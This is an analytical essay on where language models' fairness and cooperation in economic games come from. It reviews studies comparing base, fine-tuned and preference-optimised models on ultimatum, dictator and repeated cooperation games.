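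SFT changed stances quickly. Bhatia and colleagues trained four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families on one of two instruction datasets. WildChat contains real conversations between people and a chatbot, and Alpaca contains tasks and answers that a language model generated. On immigration, WildChat raised the smaller Llama model's probability of a neutral answer by 0.38, and nearly all of that change came in the first 9% of training. Alpaca raised that probability by only 0.01 but raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15. Both shifts were toward the most common stance in the training data. Of the relevant examples, 72% were neutral in WildChat and 67% were supportive in Alpaca.

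Developers built these datasets to teach models to follow instructions, not to give them views on immigration. If training on such data can give a model a political stance by accident, it could also give the model a habit of dividing things equally, even without examples of the dictator game.

Bhatia and colleagues then applied preference optimisation to the tuned models, using two popular preference datasets and three algorithms: PPO (the reinforcement learning method traditionally used in RLHF), DPO, and SimPO (a simpler variant of DPO). They conclude that this stage causes little or no drift. On one dataset, for instance, support for immigration rose by 0.11 with PPO and 0.02 with DPO. Some changes were larger, though. SimPO raised support for climate action by 0.27, more than fine-tuning on Alpaca had raised the Llama model's support for immigration.

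They attribute this to the preferred and rejected answers in these datasets usually expressing similar values. Most pairs differ in length, tone or style, and few differ in stance. The formula gives the same result, because training multiplies the probabilities of two answers with equal rewards by the same factor, which leaves the odds between them unchanged.

To test this explanation, Bhatia and colleagues built a dataset of paired answers that expressed different values. They had a Qwen model write one supportive and one opposed answer to each of 9,453 prompts, then labelled either all the supportive answers or all the opposed ones as preferred. This time DPO had a large effect on the Llama model trained on WildChat. Support for immigration rose by 0.53 when the supportive answers were preferred, and opposition rose by 0.46 when the opposed ones were. On abortion, opposition rose by 0.90,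 so preference optimisation can give the model a stance it had rarely taken before.

PPO hardly moved the same model's stance on immigration in either direction. It appears to have moved models trained on Alpaca much further, by up to 0.54, but the paper gives identical drift figures for Llama and Qwen on that dataset, so one set is probably a mistake. With PPO, a weaker penalty (a smaller β) allowed more drift, as the formula predicts, but Bhatia and colleagues report the opposite for DPO. The formula describes the ideal result of training, which actual training may not reach.

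These results are evidence against the view that RLHF alone produces the fairness. If common preference data contain as little disagreement about fair division as they do about politics, raters' choices could not have taught models to divide fairly, and the examples used in SFT are the more likely source. *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* (2026) offers similar evidence from much larger models. Google DeepMind's interpretability team applied only SFT to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, then compared them with the production models. The SFT-only and production models scored very similarly on ethical dilemmas, refusals and cheating in a programming task. The team had not expected this, and warns against assuming that it holds for other model families.

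The broader view that post-training produces the fairness can still be right, because SFT is part of post-training. But in that case models learn fairness mainly by imitating sample answers, and less from raters' approval. The effects of imitation and approval are hard to separate in practice, because developers often take their sample answers from an existing assistant. The answers in WildChat came from GPT-3.5, which had already been through RLHF, and Bhatia and colleagues trace much of the dataset's neutrality to that model's refusals to take sides. Raters who judged one model's answers may therefore influence another model that never went through preference optimisation.

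Post-training might also affect fairness differently from political opinion. Bhatia and colleagues did not test money games, and a considerate tone is arguably closer to generosity than to a position on abortion. If raters prefer the kinder of two answers that take the same stance, their choices could still teach a model to share. Researchers could test this by searching preference datasets for answers that divide money or settle a dispute, and checking whether raters chose the more equal division. Companies' private datasets may contain more of these cases than public ones.

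### What finished chatbots can show

Most of the evidence for this view comes from fully trained chatbots. In the best-known early study, Mei and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play six games 30 times in each role and compared the results with the choices of 88,595 people, mostly students. GPT-4 offered exactly half every time in both the dictator game and the ultimatum game. In the first round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4 cooperated in 91.7% of sessions and GPT-3.5 in 76.7%, compared with 45.1% of people. As a responder in the ultimatum game, GPT-4 most often said it would accept as little as $1 out of $100, though its answers had a second, smaller peak at $50.

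In every prisoner's dilemma session where GPT-4 cooperated in the first round and its partner defected, GPT-4 defected in the second. An assistant that simply gave the nicest answer would have forgiven the partner more often, at least at first. In later rounds, however, the chatbots often returned to cooperation even when the partner kept defecting.

Mei and colleagues also estimated what the chatbots acted as if they were maximising. They assumed that a player maximises

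*b* × own payoff + (1 − *b*) × partner's payoff

and found that *b* = 0.5 fitted the chatbots best and 0.6 fitted people best. The difference is small, and the formula says little about fairness. At *b* = 0.5 only the total counts, so a dictator would be indifferent between keeping everything and giving everything away. They therefore also tried a version that takes the square root of each payoff, which makes an equal split the best choice for someone who weights both players equally.

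*How Different AI Chatbots Behave?* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2024) later found similar behaviour in other companies' chatbots. It tested 17 models from five families on the same games, and most of the leading ones offered $50 out of $100 in both the dictator and the ultimatum game. Two other results are harder to explain by training on approval. Gemini 1.5 Pro often offered $90 to $99 as a proposer, and Llama 3.1 405B demanded at least $50 as a responder, whereas GPT-4 had most often been willing to accept $1. If training on approval produced all of these responses, knowing that a model was trained this way does not help much in predicting how it will play.

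Xie and colleagues also compared successive versions of the same products. The newest version of GPT-4 they tested made more uniform choices than older ones in every game but one, and GPT-3.5's choices became more uniform in three games. If the versions share a base model, this would be evidence that post-training made the choices more uniform. But OpenAI has not published what it changed between versions.

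Not all models are more generous than people. Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026), in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, tested ten leading models at different stakes. Four were consistently more generous than people, two were consistently less generous, and the other four varied with the stakes. Five of the ten offered more in the ultimatum game than in the dictator game. A model that always gave the approved split would have no reason to do this.

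Gu's *Is AI Becoming More Human?* (2026) makes the most direct case that RLHF produces the fairness. Gu extended Araujo and Uhlig's ultimatum game to five consumer chatbots (ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and two versions of Gemini), with stakes from $10 to $10,000 and either people or AI systems in each role. Proposers made 6,832 decisions and responders made 8,532. The chatbots offered between 30% and 47% of the stake, which is within the usual human range, and did not make the extreme offers that earlier models had made. Gu concludes that alignment training has moved the models closer to human norms.

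The chatbots offered 4 to 25 percentage points more when the responder was human than when it was an AI system. They also demanded 11 to 26 points more when acting for a person. Gu argues that repeated rounds of RLHF have led the models to behave as if they were human. A more modest explanation is that an assistant trained to please people treats them better than it treats machines. The inheritance view could also explain the results, since human writing contains far more about what people owe each other than about what they owe a computer program.

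Gu's conclusion also fits poorly with the claim that training on approval makes models fairer than people. The average human offer, about 40%, is near the middle of the range Gu found. Proponents of the claim would then have to use RLHF to explain both why GPT-4 gave more than people do and why newer chatbots give about the same. Unless they can predict which result a given training procedure will produce, neither result tests their view.

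Neither Mei and colleagues nor Gu compared a chatbot with its own base version, and the worked example shows why this matters. A model that ends up splitting equally 99% of the time could have started at 50% with β at 0.25, or at 1% with the same rewards and β at 0.1. Post-training would have strengthened an existing habit in the first case and nearly created one in the second, but the finished models would play almost identically. Outside researchers cannot make the comparison for closed products such as ChatGPT and Claude, because the companies do not release the base models. Xie and colleagues could have made it for one of the models they tested, Llama 3.1 405B, by playing the same games with the base version that Meta publishes.

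## The view that models hold no settled norm

A third view questions whether models have a fairness norm at all. The inheritance and post-training views both assume they do, and disagree about its source. The generosity that researchers report for a model is an average over the prompts they chose. If the split changes with the sum, the wording, the opponent or the model version, different prompts would have produced a different average, and the "norm" may be nothing more than that average. Asking which stage of training produced the norm would then be a mistake, because training would not have produced anything stable enough to trace.

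Economic theory holds that someone who prefers one option to another should rank them the same way however they are described. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, applied this standard to attitudes to risk. All twelve of their models avoided risk to some degree and rejected clearly inferior options, but the preferences estimated from their choices failed invariance tests across prompts. Preferences about dividing money could be just as unstable.

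### One game under sixteen conditions

Araujo and Uhlig's ultimatum game experiment shows how much can depend on the prompt. They gave six models $10, $100, $1,000 or $10,000 to divide. The model either played for itself or advised a human, and the responder was either a human or another AI, for 16 conditions in total. They ran each condition 50 or 100 times, each time in a fresh context, and asked for a reason along with the offer. In a second set of prompts, the models stated the lowest share they would accept.

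| Model | Mean offer | Mean lowest acceptable share | Variation in offers explained by stake alone | Variation explained by stake, role and opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 32B | 33.1% | 16.5% | 9% | 94% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2% | 11.8% | 7% | 89% |
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | 0.2% | 0% | 29% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9% | 36.3% | 37% | 84% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1% | 10.0% | 5% | 85% |
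| Mistral 7B | 62.3% | 46.7% | 8% | 14% |

GPT-5 mini proposed close to what a self-interested player would. Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B offered more than 60% on average, although human responders almost always accept half.

Llama 3.3 70B's mean offer of 44% resembles human offers, but it averages over two roles in which the model behaved in opposite ways. When the model played for itself against another AI, it gave away nearly everything. When it advised a human instead, its estimated offer was about 72 percentage points lower, with the stake and the opponent held constant.

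As responders, most of the models would accept small amounts, but Mistral 7B mostly insisted on an equal split, and Llama 3.2 3B demanded at least half unless it was playing for itself against another AI. People also accept less than they usually offer, so a gap between the two amounts doesn't show that a model is incoherent. One of DeepSeek's results is harder to reconcile, because the model told humans to offer an AI about 10% but demanded more than that when it took the AI's place. Araujo and Uhlig calculate that a human who followed its advice would have lost the whole payoff.

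Araujo and Uhlig also consider whether the models were merely copying the experimental literature, which they call Parrot Mode, and conclude that this played little or no role. They base this on the reasons the models gave. Many treat rejection as the main danger and generosity as the way to avoid it. In one, Mistral recommends keeping $1 and giving an AI $9 so that the human is likely to end up with something. The paper's revised abstract accordingly attributes the most generous offers to the risk of rejection, not to altruism. Other reasons misuse game theory, for example by calling the game zero-sum, which a model reciting the literature should not do. Offers of 90% are also far above the human averages in that literature.

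However, a model's stated reason is also generated text, and Araujo and Uhlig warn that it does not reliably show how the model arrived at its offer. Many models continued to produce text about fairness in conditions where they no longer split equally.

### Wording, stakes and versions

Araujo and Uhlig used one wording per condition, so their results don't show how much the wording contributed. To measure this in the dictator game, Einwiller and colleagues wrote ten instructions with the same meaning and ran each ten times on eight models. They separately varied the sum, the unit and the system prompt (the standing instruction a model receives before the user's message).

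Most of the models usually split equally, and DeepSeek V3 and Claude 3 Haiku stayed close to half when the wording, sum or unit changed. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok 3 mini were erratic. Gemini gave away far more when the prompt called the currency "BTC" rather than "Bitcoin", and it became more generous as the sum grew, whereas people become less generous. Some models, including Gemini and GPT-4.1 mini, also gave more under the long system prompts that DeepSeek and Grok use in their own products. Persona prompts and changes to a model's internal activity can move the split too, but researchers use those to change behaviour, whereas abbreviating the currency's name should make no difference.

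Polachek and colleagues found that repeating an instruction can change a model's offer in the ultimatum game. Their prompt began with an instruction to respond as if human, and a second version repeated it near the end. The repetition raised the estimated offer by about 30 percentage points for Kimi K1.5 and 21 for Claude Opus, and lowered it by 7 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Of the ten models tested, five offered more when the other side could refuse, and the other five offered less on average. GPT-4 offered 48% to 50% in the dictator game and 17% to 32% in the ultimatum game, where the other side can refuse. Neither fairness nor strategy explains these lower offers, but the prompts might. They came from a 2011 experiment by Andersen and colleagues in Northeast India, whose instructions deliberately encouraged low offers. The instructions for both games explain that the smallest offer earns the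 proposer the most, but the ultimatum version also includes a long argument that a responder should accept it. A model influenced by that argument would offer less in the ultimatum game even if it understood the threat of rejection.

Cooperation also varies between versions of a model. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* reports on 25 models from seven developers in 38 games. The models were similar in coordination, competition and depth of strategic reasoning, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Among OpenAI's Mini models, cooperation fell from 50.3% in GPT-4o Mini to 38.5% in GPT-4.1 Mini and 6.3% in GPT-5 Mini. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8.3% in Gemini 2.0 to 56.8% in Gemini 3.

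This is strong evidence against a single norm common to all language models, but weaker evidence against a norm in each one, since Anthropic's four larger models were within 2.5 percentage points of one another. Even so, a model's cooperation is a poor guide to how it will divide money. In games where two models each demanded a share of a sum, average demands were between 32% and 51% however cooperative the model was elsewhere. The study also leaves open how much wording matters. Its author planned tests with different cover stories and framings but did not run them at scale, and the larger models played only one trial in each condition.

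### Recognising the game

A model could also appear fair because its training data included the experiment. Many papers and textbooks report how people play the ultimatum game, and a model that recognises the game could repeat the published figures. The model would then have inherited fairness from text only in a very narrow sense, and we could not infer from its answers how it would divide a bill or settle a dispute that economists have not studied.

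This kind of recall does occur. Polachek and colleagues quote some of the reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 wrote before making an offer out of 20 rupees. In it, the model writes that proposers in the "classic Ultimatum Game" offer 30% to 40% on average, converts this to 6 to 8 rupees, and weighs that against the advice in the instructions.

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, make the general argument that an observer cannot tell whether models have developed a convention or are reproducing known findings. They showed 14 models the rules of a coordination game from a published study of emerging conventions and asked whether the game resembled anything in social science. Most identified the type of game and the best move after a success. Barrie and Törnberg doubt that disguising the game would help, because a model is likely to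 recognise its structure, and they suggest inventing a completely new game.

The 11–20 game, which is less famous, offers a partial test of whether models' earlier human-like results came from memory. Two players each request between 11 and 20 shekels and receive what they request, and a player who asks for exactly one less than the other gets 20 more. Gao, Burtch and colleagues (2024), in *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates*, found that the models of the time could recite the instructions of classic games perfectly but not those of this one. People most often choose 17, but most of the models chose 19 or 20, which fits the memory explanation. But the game measures how many steps ahead a player reasons, not fairness, so a model could play it differently from people and still have a norm of equal division.

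Changing the payoffs of a familiar game is more informative. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023) compares two students preparing for a game theory exam. One memorises particular answers and fails when the payoffs change, while the other learns the principle and can apply it to a new game.

Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, ran this test on twelve open models small enough to run on one consumer graphics card. The responder received fixed offers of between 10 and 50 points out of 100, first under the usual rules and then with a guaranteed 40 points for refusing. With that guarantee, a responder who wants only points should refuse anything below 40, while one repeating the human result would still refuse only offers below about a third.

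Only a small distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 had its threshold where the new payoffs required. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer under both sets of rules, even 10 points when refusing would have earned it 40. Qwen3-32B had no threshold under the usual rules, but under the new ones it refused offers of up to 30 and accepted 33 and 37. Bin Tareaf interprets this as a memorised boundary, because it falls at the human threshold rather than at 40.

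Inequality aversion could produce the same boundary. In Fehr and Schmidt's formula, a responder with an α of zero doesn't mind being behind and accepts any positive offer under the usual rules. In the altered game, refusing gives the responder 40 points and the proposer nothing. The responder ends up 40 points ahead, so refusal has a value of 40(1 − β), where β measures dislike of being ahead. A responder with a β between about 0.18 and 0.25 would therefore refuse 30 points and accept 33, as Qwen3-32B did, and those values overlap the typical human range. The altered game shows that most of these models did not maximise points, but in this case it can't distinguish memory from a mild dislike of being ahead.

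Another of Bin Tareaf's variants gives clearer evidence of recall. It changed the repeated prisoner's dilemma so that cooperating gave a higher payoff than defecting in every round. Qwen3-32B cooperated throughout the first nine rounds but defected in 32% of final rounds, although only the standard game gives a reason to defect there.

Bin Tareaf also asked the models whether they recognised each game, and found that their answers did not predict how they played. This weakens Barrie and Törnberg's argument that a model that can name a game may be reciting its published results. New games would avoid this problem. *General Social Agents* (2025) uses three-player division games that were not in the model's training data to test predictions of what people will do. The same games could show how much a model gives when it has no published results to repeat.

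### Telling a conditional norm from noise

Defenders of the other two views can reply that human giving varies too. In Andersen and colleagues' experiment, average offers fell from 24% when the stake was 20 rupees to 12% when it was 20,000, but few people would conclude that the participants had no norms. A norm can be conditional. Someone may share small sums equally and large ones less equally, or treat a friend differently from a company. Variation across conditions is therefore compatible with a norm, but the kind of variation matters.

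Part of the answer is statistical. The variance of a model's offers has two components:

total variance = average variance within conditions + variance of the condition averages

Noise makes a model's offers vary within a condition, while a conditional norm makes them vary between conditions. In Araujo and Uhlig's experiment, the stake, the role and the opponent together explain at least 84% of the variation for four of the six models. The published standard errors imply that offers from DeepSeek's model typically differed by about 5 percentage points from the value fitted for their condition. Offers from Mistral 7B differed by about 20 points, and most of their variation remains unexplained.

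Low variance within a condition does not, however, show that a model holds a settled norm. As a dictator in Polachek and colleagues' experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave exactly half in all 300 runs with 20 rupees and all 300 with 200. With 2,000 rupees it always gave exactly 20%, and with 200,000 it always gave exactly half. These changes do not follow any recognisable rule about stakes.

A conditional norm should also shift in a direction that one can predict from the situation. Two of Araujo and Uhlig's models show the difference. These are the offers that their regression gives for the lowest and highest stakes:

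| Model's role and opponent | DeepSeek, $10 | DeepSeek, $10,000 | Gemma, $10 | Gemma, $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plays for itself against an AI | 54% | 6% | 50% | 5% |
| Plays for itself against a human | 50% | 50% | 11% | 29% |
| Advises a human against an AI | 10% | 10% | about 0% | 86% |
| Advises a human against a human | 49% | 46% | about 0% | 7% |

DeepSeek's offers nearly follow a simple rule. A human responder gets about half at any stake, and an AI gets less, except when the model plays for itself over a small sum. Gemma's offers are almost as regular, but the model tells a human to give an AI nothing out of $10 and most of $10,000, which neither fairness nor self-interest would predict.

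In Ozkes and Hanaki's *Ultimatum bargaining* (2024), people generally treated human and algorithmic opponents alike, but they gave up more money when a human would benefit from the algorithm's earnings. A model that favours humans by a wide margin is therefore not copying typical human play, though it may be following an understandable rule of its own. All five chatbots tested by Gu favoured human responders, whereas Gemma's average offer to humans was about 24 percentage points lower than its offer to AI systems.

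Most existing experiments apply this test loosely. Repeating one prompt measures only the randomness of sampling, and a model that always answers one wording the same way may answer a paraphrase differently, so the variance within a condition should include variation across paraphrases, as in Einwiller and colleagues' design. Researchers should also state the direction of the effect they expect before they run the models. Araujo and Uhlig's regression has a separate starting level and slope for each combination of role and opponent, so it can fit Gemma's strange pattern about as easily as DeepSeek's sensible one.

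Bin Tareaf separated changes to a prompt's form, which present the same information differently, from changes to its content, such as a new persona, a moral framing or a different group size. Changes of form shifted behaviour significantly in 8 of 71 comparisons, while changes of content did so in 56 of 111. Models that responded only to superficial features of a prompt would not show this difference. However, some changes of form had very large effects, such as listing the two actions in the opposite order, which lowered Qwen3-14B's cooperation by 58 percentage points. The counts come from games of cooperation and coordination, because Bin Tareaf ran too few sessions of the ultimatum game to test it in the same way.

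Reciprocity means responding to a partner in kind, and some models clearly do this. In the 25-model comparison, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 92.8% of rounds after its partner had cooperated and in 4.5% after its partner had defected. For Gemini 3 Flash, the figures were 83.6% and 0.3%. GPT-5 Nano hardly cooperated in either case, so its behavior was consistent but not reciprocal. Llama 3.3 70B reversed the reciprocal pattern, cooperating more often after a defection (22.2%) than after cooperation (14.3%).

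Returning cooperation can also be good strategy in a repeated game, so the last round is better evidence of whether a model holds a norm. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time up to the ninth round and never in the tenth, which is how a player would act if it cooperated only to keep its partner cooperating. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 57% of final rounds, when the partner could no longer respond. It may have a norm of cooperation that does not depend on future gain, or it may have failed to apply the reasoning that favors defection. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

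The sceptical view therefore fits Mistral 7B, whose offers vary widely within a condition, and Gemma 3 27B, whose offers are regular but follow no sensible rule. It fits Claude Opus 4.6 much less well. Where a model does have a conditional norm, the norm's origin is harder to trace, because two versions of the model can have the same average offer and follow different rules. Researchers who want to know what a stage of training changed have to compare the versions condition by condition.

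## The same models before and after post-training

Developers of open models often release the base model as well as the finished assistant, so researchers can give both the same game and attribute any difference to post-training. Two studies from 2026 did this with many models. Shapira and colleagues checked how well the models predicted choices people had made. In *COOPSHIFT*, Liu, Du and colleagues had copies of each model play one another for 200 rounds.

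### Predicting people's choices

Shapira and colleagues assembled 120 pairs from 23 model families. Each pair consists of a base model and an aligned model from the same developer. The pairs therefore show the effect of post-training as a whole, not of any one stage. The test material was 10,050 decisions that people had made in four kinds of game:

- bargaining, in which two players take turns proposing how to divide a sum that may lose value each round (1,788 decisions)
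- negotiation, in which a buyer and a seller exchange price offers (1,182)
- persuasion, in which a seller who profits from every sale describes a product over 20 rounds, and the person decides whether to buy (3,180)
- matrix games, meaning ten rounds of either the prisoner's dilemma or a coordination game called Battle of the Sexes (3,900)

The people were playing against language models, or against strategies taken from one, though they did not know this for certain.

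Each prompt gave the model the rules, the participant's role and the record of the game up to the decision. The prompt ended in an unfinished data field, so that the next token should be a choice such as "accept" or "reject". The researchers read the probabilities of those tokens without having the model write anything. If a model assigns 0.54 to "accept", 0.36 to "reject" and 0.10 to everything else, its predicted chance of acceptance is 0.54/(0.54 + 0.36), or 60%. This procedure works for both base and aligned models.

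Each model's score was the correlation between its predictions and what people did, with acceptance counted as 1 and refusal as 0. The model in each pair with the higher correlation won the comparison. A pair was excluded from a game if either model put less than 80% of its probability on the available choices, or if both correlations were below 0.3. Base models won 213 of the 235 remaining comparisons.

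| Game | Base wins to aligned wins | First round only | Later rounds only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75 to 4 | 32 to 61 | 82 to 4 |
| Negotiation | 25 to 1 | 33 to 39 | 56 to 1 |
| Persuasion | 32 to 4 | 23 to 30 | 31 to 8 |
| Matrix games | 81 to 13 | – | – |

The filters apply separately to each column, so the columns contain different numbers of pairs.

Some of the differences within pairs were large. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B had a correlation of 0.45 with people's bargaining decisions, as high as any base model reached, while its instruction-tuned version had a correlation of −0.03. For Llama 3 70B, the correlation went from 0.35 to −0.36, so the tuned model tended to assign a higher probability of acceptance to offers that people refused. The base models predicted people's decisions better than the aligned ones, but not very well, since a correlation of 0.45 accounts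 for only a fifth of the variation.

The researchers calculated the published significance levels as if the 235 comparisons were independent, but 97 of them involve Qwen models and some pairs share a base model. Base models still won most comparisons in each of the seven largest families, and they won 380 of 480 without the filters.

Prompt format explains at most part of the margin. In the main comparison, base models received plain text and aligned models received the chat format they had trained on. Base models won by 9.7 to 1. When both received plain text, the ratio was 5.0 to 1. When both received the chat format, which the base models had not trained on, it was 5.3 to 1.

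Prompt wording mattered even less. The researchers compared ten versions of the bargaining and negotiation prompts, including ones that told the model to value fairness, to maximise its own gain or to follow its gut feeling. Base models won 959 of 1,003 comparisons. The standard wording asks the model to make a move as the participant. When the prompt instead asked it to predict what the participant decided, base models still won 105 of 108 comparisons.

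### Single decisions

In the first round, before any history had built up, the aligned models did better in bargaining, negotiation and persuasion, though only the bargaining lead is statistically significant. From the second round on, base models won almost every comparison. The lead also switched in the prisoner's dilemma, where aligned models led by 20 to 12 over the first three rounds and base models led by 93 to 23 over the next four.

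Shapira and colleagues therefore tested decisions with no history. Aligned models won 57 comparisons to base models' 14 on 2,416 matrix games that people had played once, and led in all twelve types of game. They also won 62 to 28 on 1,001 choices between two lotteries, which involve no other player.

The 57-to-14 result for one-shot games conflicts with the paper's list of results for individual pairs, which gives one-shot correlations between −0.13 and 0.16. No pair in that range would have passed the 0.3 threshold, so the list and the 57-to-14 result cannot both be right as described. The results for lotteries and the first round of bargaining don't depend on those figures, and they point the same way.

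Shapira and colleagues attribute this pattern to what they call a normative bias, which improves predictions where people roughly follow a normative standard and worsens them where people don't. In the one-shot games, that standard is the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. People's choices correlated with it at 0.62, aligned models' predictions at 0.41 on average, and base models' at 0.28.

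This argument relies on two different norms. Raters approve of cooperative and fair answers, but the equilibrium of a one-shot prisoner's dilemma is for both players to defect. A model that moves closer to equilibrium play has not become fairer and may have become less fair. So even if the one-shot result is sound, it does not support the idea that raters' approval taught models to share.

Shapira and colleagues also argue that post-training leaves a model's knowledge of people intact and changes which patterns it expresses. They suggest the KL-penalty formula as the mechanism, because it would make rarer responses such as retaliation rarer still. Post-trained models don't predict worse everywhere, which rules out general damage. This is weaker evidence that the knowledge in question survived, because a model could keep what it needs to predict choices in a lottery and lose what it needs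 to predict retaliation in the eighth round of a repeated game. None of the ten prompt wordings recovered the base model's accuracy, including the one that asked directly for a prediction.

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, using a much larger collection of about 26 million responses from 208,021 participants in psychology experiments, including public goods games and repeated two-player games. In the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families, base models predicted these responses better than their post-trained versions in almost every comparison, as measured by the probability each model gave to each response. The average effect was small, at 0.11 standard deviations for instruction-tuned models, but it grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5.

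The post-trained models were also worse at identifying people's most likely choice, so more rigid answers don't fully explain the decline. A model that always predicts the most likely choice misses the variety in what people do, but it would still get that choice right. Fine-tuning can also improve predictions. Centaur, which was fine-tuned on people's responses in some of these experiments, predicted people better than its base model did on experiments it had not seen, so the direction of the change depends on what developers train the model to imitate.

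The two studies disagree about choices between gambles. Binz and colleagues found base models ahead in every domain, including risky choice and economic games, and their collection includes the one-shot matrix games that Shapira and colleagues used. The results probably differ because Binz and colleagues' prompts contain a participant's whole session. By the fiftieth trial, the prompt includes 49 earlier choices by the same person, even if no trial affects the next. The base models' advantage may therefore come partly from picking up one person's habits, which is close to the task they were trained on, and not only from capturing how people treat each other. Shapira and colleagues' prompts also include the participant's earlier moves, so the same doubt applies to their later rounds. Results for individual games would help settle the question, but Binz and colleagues do not give them.

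### Playing for 200 rounds

Liu and colleagues compared how models play games at different stages of post-training. They tested seven lineages, each with a base model, a checkpoint after SFT and a later, aligned checkpoint. The models are small, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Copies of the same checkpoint played each other in seven games with 84 payoff settings, and the model wrote a reason before every move. The prompt gave a 99% chance of another round and set the goal of earning as many points as possible in the long run.

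In five of the games, every player has the same two options. One is a public goods game, and in another, three players choose whether to hold back when drawing on a shared resource. In the donation game, a three-player prisoner's dilemma, each player can pay a cost to benefit the other two. In the volunteer's dilemma, one player has to bear a cost for everyone. In the assurance game, players who join a project are paid only if enough others join. The sixth game is a trust game with one investor and two trustees, each with two options. In the seventh, the traveller's dilemma, players claim amounts of money, so Liu and colleagues report it separately.

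The main variable was how many past rounds the models were shown. Liu and colleagues had earlier found that language models can cooperate less when their prompts contain more past rounds, which they called the memory curse. Here they compared games that showed players the last two rounds with games that showed the last forty. Averaged over the six two-option games, the longer history lowered cooperation by about 1 percentage point in base models, 8 points after SFT and 11 points after later optimisation.

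Cooperation fell at every SFT and aligned checkpoint, but rose slightly or held steady in five of the seven base models. Post-training weakened the effect only in the InternLM2 lineage, where cooperation fell by 7.6 points in the base model and by less than 3 points afterwards.

Most of the extra decline was already present by the end of SFT, which fits the finding in *Value Drifts* that SFT has the largest effect on a model's stances. The evidence is thin because there are only seven lineages and they differ a lot. The published averages imply a 95% interval of roughly 0.2 to 13.7 points for the extra decline by the end of SFT. The interval for the further decline between SFT and the aligned checkpoint includes zero.

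Liu and colleagues suggest a feedback loop in which a model that withdraws after a defection gives its partners a reason to withdraw too, and cooperation breaks down if neither side readily resumes it. They point to a similar pattern in people, who tend to contribute less than others did, so that contributions decline over time. A fall in cooperation after a long history therefore doesn't by itself distinguish models from people.

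### Are base models more cooperative?

With forty visible rounds, base models cooperated more on average than their post-trained versions in every two-option game. One example is the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose three players each receive 4 points if anyone volunteers, and volunteering costs 1.5 points. A volunteer ends with 2.5 points whatever the others do. Someone who doesn't volunteer gets 4 if another player does and nothing if nobody does. The table gives the percentage who volunteered at four levels of cost, followed by two benchmarks.

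| Cost as a share of the benefit | 12.5% | 37.5% | 62.5% | 87.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base models | 80.6 | 76.6 | 75.1 | 70.2 |
| After SFT | 51.9 | 49.3 | 44.2 | 42.3 |
| Aligned | 46.0 | 42.6 | 36.5 | 33.8 |
| Self-interested players | 65 | 39 | 21 | 6 |
| Best rate for the group | 80 | 65 | 54 | 46 |

Both benchmarks assume a single round in which all three players volunteer independently with the same probability *p*. Let *B* be the benefit and *c* the cost. Volunteering earns *B* − *c*. Not volunteering earns *B* only if at least one of the other two volunteers, so its expected value is *B*(1 − (1 − *p*)²). Self-interested players are indifferent when these two values are equal, which gives *p* = 1 − √(*c*/*B*). A player's expected score is *B*(1 − (1 − *p*)³) − *pc*, which is highest when *p* = 1 − √(*c*/(3*B*)).

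At the lowest cost, the base models volunteer at almost exactly the best rate for the group, but at the highest cost they volunteer far too often. If players volunteered independently at that cost, each would earn 36% of the benefit at the base models' average rate in the table and 41% at the aligned models', because so much of the volunteering would be redundant. Players who took turns would earn more, and each would volunteer in one round out of three whatever the cost. So a high rate of volunteering is a poor measure of concern for the group.

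The base models' cooperation rate also hardly changes with the payoffs. As the payoff lost by volunteering rises to seven times its initial level, the self-interested benchmark falls by 58 points and the base models' rate falls by 10. In the other four games in which all players have the same two options, the base average changes by less than 3 points across the range of payoffs. Base models might be following a norm of cooperating whatever the payoffs, choosing without regard to the question, or failing to understand the game.

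The averages hide seven very different models. These are the base models' cooperation rates in per cent with forty visible rounds, averaged over the payoff settings:

| Base model | Public goods | Shared resource | Donation | Volunteer | Assurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99 |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | 99 | 91 | 96 | 97 | 99 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98 | 84 | 89 | 98 | 99 |
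| Mistral 7B | 48 | 63 | 48 | 51 | 73 |
| InternLM2 7B | 37 | 44 | 42 | 36 | 41 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 10 | 48 | 2 | 57 | 96 |
| Qwen3 8B | 16 | 26 | 1 | 91 | 100 |

The first three nearly always cooperate. However, SmolLM2's play in the traveller's dilemma suggests that it isn't a committed cooperator. In that game, two players each claim an amount, and both receive the lower of the two claims, with a bonus for the lower claimant and a penalty for the higher. Players who trust each other should both claim a lot. SmolLM2's base model made a highly competitive claim, only about 4% of the way from the minimum to the maximum. A fixed habit, such as taking the first option offered, would explain both results better than a cooperative norm would. Liu and colleagues don't report reversing the order of the options or checking comprehension. Bin Tareaf found that option order can matter a great deal.

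Mistral and InternLM2 look closer to indifferent. Mistral's rate was between 48% and 51% in three of the games, about what random choice would produce, and neither model's rate changed much with the payoffs.

OLMo 3 and Qwen3, the two newest base models, clearly play the games differently. They almost never donate in the donation game, where giving always costs the player points in the current round, and they almost always join the assurance project, where joining pays if the others join. OLMo's volunteering also fell from 83% to 30% as the cost rose, a much steeper decline than in its post-trained versions. Both models seem to have understood the rules, and they show no general norm of cooperation.

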